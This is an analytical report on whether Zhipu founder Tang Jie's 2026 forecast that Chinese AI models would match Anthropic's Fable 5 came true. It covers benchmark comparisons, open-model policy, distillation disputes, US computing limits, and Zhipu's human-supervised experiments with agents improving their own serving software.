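Tang gave no date and named no model, so reporters supplied their own. Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, and Tom's Hardware (2026), in *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk*, both took him to mean before the end of the year. According to one headline for Udinmwen's article, Tang promised that GLM itself would be "Mythos-class" before the first quarter of 2027. But the question was about Chinese models in general, so a model from Moonshot or DeepSeek would count too. The end of the year is a reasonable deadline,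 since the quarter Musk named begins on 1 January. If Musk meant the end of that quarter, the deadline is some time in March.

### Whether he had changed his mind

Tang's forecast and his January warning can both be correct, because a Chinese model could match Fable 5 while American companies build better models. Suppose Fable 5 scores 100 points in June and the best Chinese model scores 93. If a Chinese company releases a model that scores 100 by December, the forecast is correct. But if the best American model scores 114 by then, the gap has doubled from seven points to 14.

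A hidden lead could grow in the same way. A Chinese company could match Fable 5 and still be far behind unreleased models such as Anthropic's Model 2.

Tang's tone had changed, however. In January he had teased Chinese developers for feeling good about their open releases, and in June he was confident just after an open release of his own. He may have changed his mind because of GLM-5.2. The research firm Proximal called it the first model to really narrow everyone else's gap with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to 华尔街见闻. But on Artificial Analysis's index it was no closer to the best closed model than GLM-4.7 had been in early January. Its coding results were a better reason for optimism than its general ability.

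He also had a product to sell. Foreign customers had just lost access to Fable 5, and Zhipu was offering them a cheap alternative. A forecast that something as good was coming soon might persuade them to switch. Zhipu would also seek new money from investors that September. He gave no date and did not define success, so the prediction carried little risk for him.

Tang had sounded just as ambitious before the warning. In a letter to staff on 8 January, the day of the listing, he announced GLM-5 and said Zhipu aimed to become a global leader in large language models that year, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026). Two days later he told the summit that China might be falling further behind. His ambition for Zhipu was compatible with his worry about China, and he seems to have held both in January. He therefore need not have changed his mind before his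 June reply, although GLM-5.2 probably made him more confident.

### The July memo and Beijing's plans

In July Tang told his staff that Zhipu would put artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term sales. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* quotes him as writing in an internal memo that "Anything short of the summit is failure". He listed four areas of research: long tasks, teams of agents that check one another's work, models that train by playing against themselves, and safeguards that improve along with a model's abilities. The first and third continued the programme he had presented in January, which aimed for models that could set their own tasks.

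Bloomberg also saw a July memo, apparently the same one, in which Tang argued that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible rather than be controlled by a select few. He wrote that security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* points out that his position conflicted with a plan under discussion in Beijing. Reuters had just reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open models.

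People who agree with Tang argue that many independent testers find flaws faster than one company's staff. Their opponents reply that a company cannot recall or repair a model once others have downloaded it, and that anyone with the parameters and a modest budget can remove its safeguards. The Next Web reports that there is no clear empirical answer yet, and that Zhipu benefits from openness because its models spread around the world by being free.

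Zhipu did not always follow the principle itself. It had already kept some of its newest models closed at first. In November it offered GLM-5.4 through its paid coding subscription more than a week before the model's official release on 2 December, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

The July memo seems more favorable to open models than Tang's January remark that Chinese companies were releasing them to make themselves feel good, but the two views are compatible. The memo argued that people are safer when they can use and examine the best models, while Tang's point in January was that success among open models did not prove China was ahead. Circumstances had also changed. Washington had shown in June how quickly a government could take a closed model away from foreign customers, and Beijing was now considering limits that would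 hurt Zhipu's business abroad.

Such limits would also make the gap harder to measure. If foreign testers could not use the best Chinese models, public indexes would understate China's ability, much as they understate America's when they leave out unreleased models. This had not happened on any large scale by early December, when Artificial Analysis was still ranking new models from Zhipu and MiniMax.

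### Models that improve their own systems

Tang's most detailed later statement was about recursive self-improvement, which could widen the gap if American companies do more of it. On 17 September he wrote that Zhipu was still far from it but that "the smallest loop" of it already existed. An agent running on GLM-5.3 had rewritten much of the software that runs a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on Chinese chips. Within two weeks the system's throughput, the amount it processes in a given time, had roughly tripled. *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* ("The smallest loop of recursive self-improvement has appeared"; 吕, 2026) reports that the agent did most of the work.

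The hard part was telling the agent what had gone wrong. According to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie posts that Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of RSI"), an agent that learns only that throughput has fallen by 20 per cent cannot tell which part to fix, and each full test takes hours. Tang's team therefore built quick checks that show whether a calculation is correct, which steps take the most time and which option works best under which conditions. Using these checks, the agent traced one delay to a fault in how the system transferred data between chips, and cut the overhead of those transfers from more than 30 per cent to less than 1 per cent. People still set the goals, designed the checks and reviewed every risky change.

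This work addresses two of China's disadvantages, the poor software for its chips and the computing power that companies use to serve customers. A company that uses eight of its ten units of computing power for customers has two left for research, but would have more than seven if it served them three times as efficiently. Zhipu's real gain was probably much smaller, because it started from a first attempt on unfamiliar hardware, which human engineers would also have improved. But the system ran on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, so even a modest improvement would free a lot of computing power.

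Zhipu planned to go much further, setting aside 60 per cent of the RMB33.5 billion it raised in September, or about RMB20 billion, for self-improvement. It intended to train its next model in environments that the previous one had built. American companies were doing similar work with stronger models. Huxiu reported that by August Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's model-development tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Zhipu's self-improvement work would narrow the gap only if it sped up research more than Anthropic's did.

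In October Tang told a conference that AI could no longer learn everything from data and had to learn from people how to solve complex problems (东方财富网, *智谱唐杰：以前AI从数据中学习，现在AI要向人类学习*, "AI used to learn from data and must now learn from humans", 2026). By early November he was calling self-improvement a critical path to artificial general intelligence. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, adds that Tang saw new risks for human oversight.

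### The forecast in December 2026

Some people thought a Chinese company had caught up within a month of Tang's reply. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that it had surprised the American industry. The article's headline described the model as "just as good and half the price". Direct comparisons with Fable 5 gave mixed results.

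| Test | Chinese model | Compared with Fable 5 | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML web design, June | GLM-5.2 | Ahead | Design Arena |
| Front-end coding, July | Kimi K3 | Ahead | Arena's users |
| 35 benchmarks, July | Kimi K3 | Ahead on 12 | Moonshot |
| Combined index, July | Kimi K3 | Behind | Artificial Analysis |
| Cybersecurity, August | GLM-5.3 | Level with Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards | Zhipu |

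The two clear wins were both in building web pages, where GLM-5.2 was already close to Fable 5 when Tang made his forecast. If those wins were enough to fulfill the forecast, he would have been predicting something that had almost happened already.

The cybersecurity claim by Zhipu that To Vima reports would be more impressive if outsiders confirmed it. Only weeks earlier, British and American testers had found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at cybersecurity. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that Zhipu also claimed a 50 per cent gain on a coding benchmark. But Bloomberg expected GLM-5.3 only to help the company close the gap with models such as Fable 5 (*Z.ai to Rival Anthropic, OpenAI in Coding With New AI Model*, 2026).

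By December the best Chinese candidates were MiniMax-M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which both scored 47 on version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of Tang's own GLM-5.4. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"; 祁, 2026) and Huxiu both compare the Chinese models with Claude Fable 5.2. That comparison is right for the current gap, but Tang's forecast was about Fable 5, and Anthropic did not release Fable 5.2 until November. No model scored more than 58 when version 5 of the index came out in October, so the two Chinese models were at most 11 points behind Fable 5 and perhaps much closer.

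On the evidence up to 8 December, Tang's forecast had come true for web design but not for general ability. Huxiu praised MiniMax-M4 and GLM-5.4 for improving on earlier versions but did not suggest that either had matched Fable 5. The same was true of Teortaxes's forecast of November or December, and the quarter Musk had forecast had not yet begun.

Tang could not have foreseen everything that slowed Chinese companies in the autumn. 祁, an AI entrepreneur, points to American efforts to stop "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In February, Anthropic had said that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. According to To Vima, it later accused Zhipu too. Neither Zhipu nor Moonshot commented. These are Anthropic's own findings. 祁 concedes that nobody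 can yet tell how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress.

If collecting answers from closed American models contributed a lot to Chinese progress, Tang's January reason was better than it first appeared. A closed model helps competitors much less once its maker blocks them from collecting its answers. American companies could then widen the gap by keeping their models closed and guarding access to them.

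The United States also tightened limits on some of the advanced computing that Chinese companies use abroad. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing* (2026) reported in late November that GLM-5.5, which people had expected that month, might not arrive until 2027. Moonshot's wait between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. If these delays happen, Tang will be right only if another Chinese company matches Fable 5 by the end of the year.
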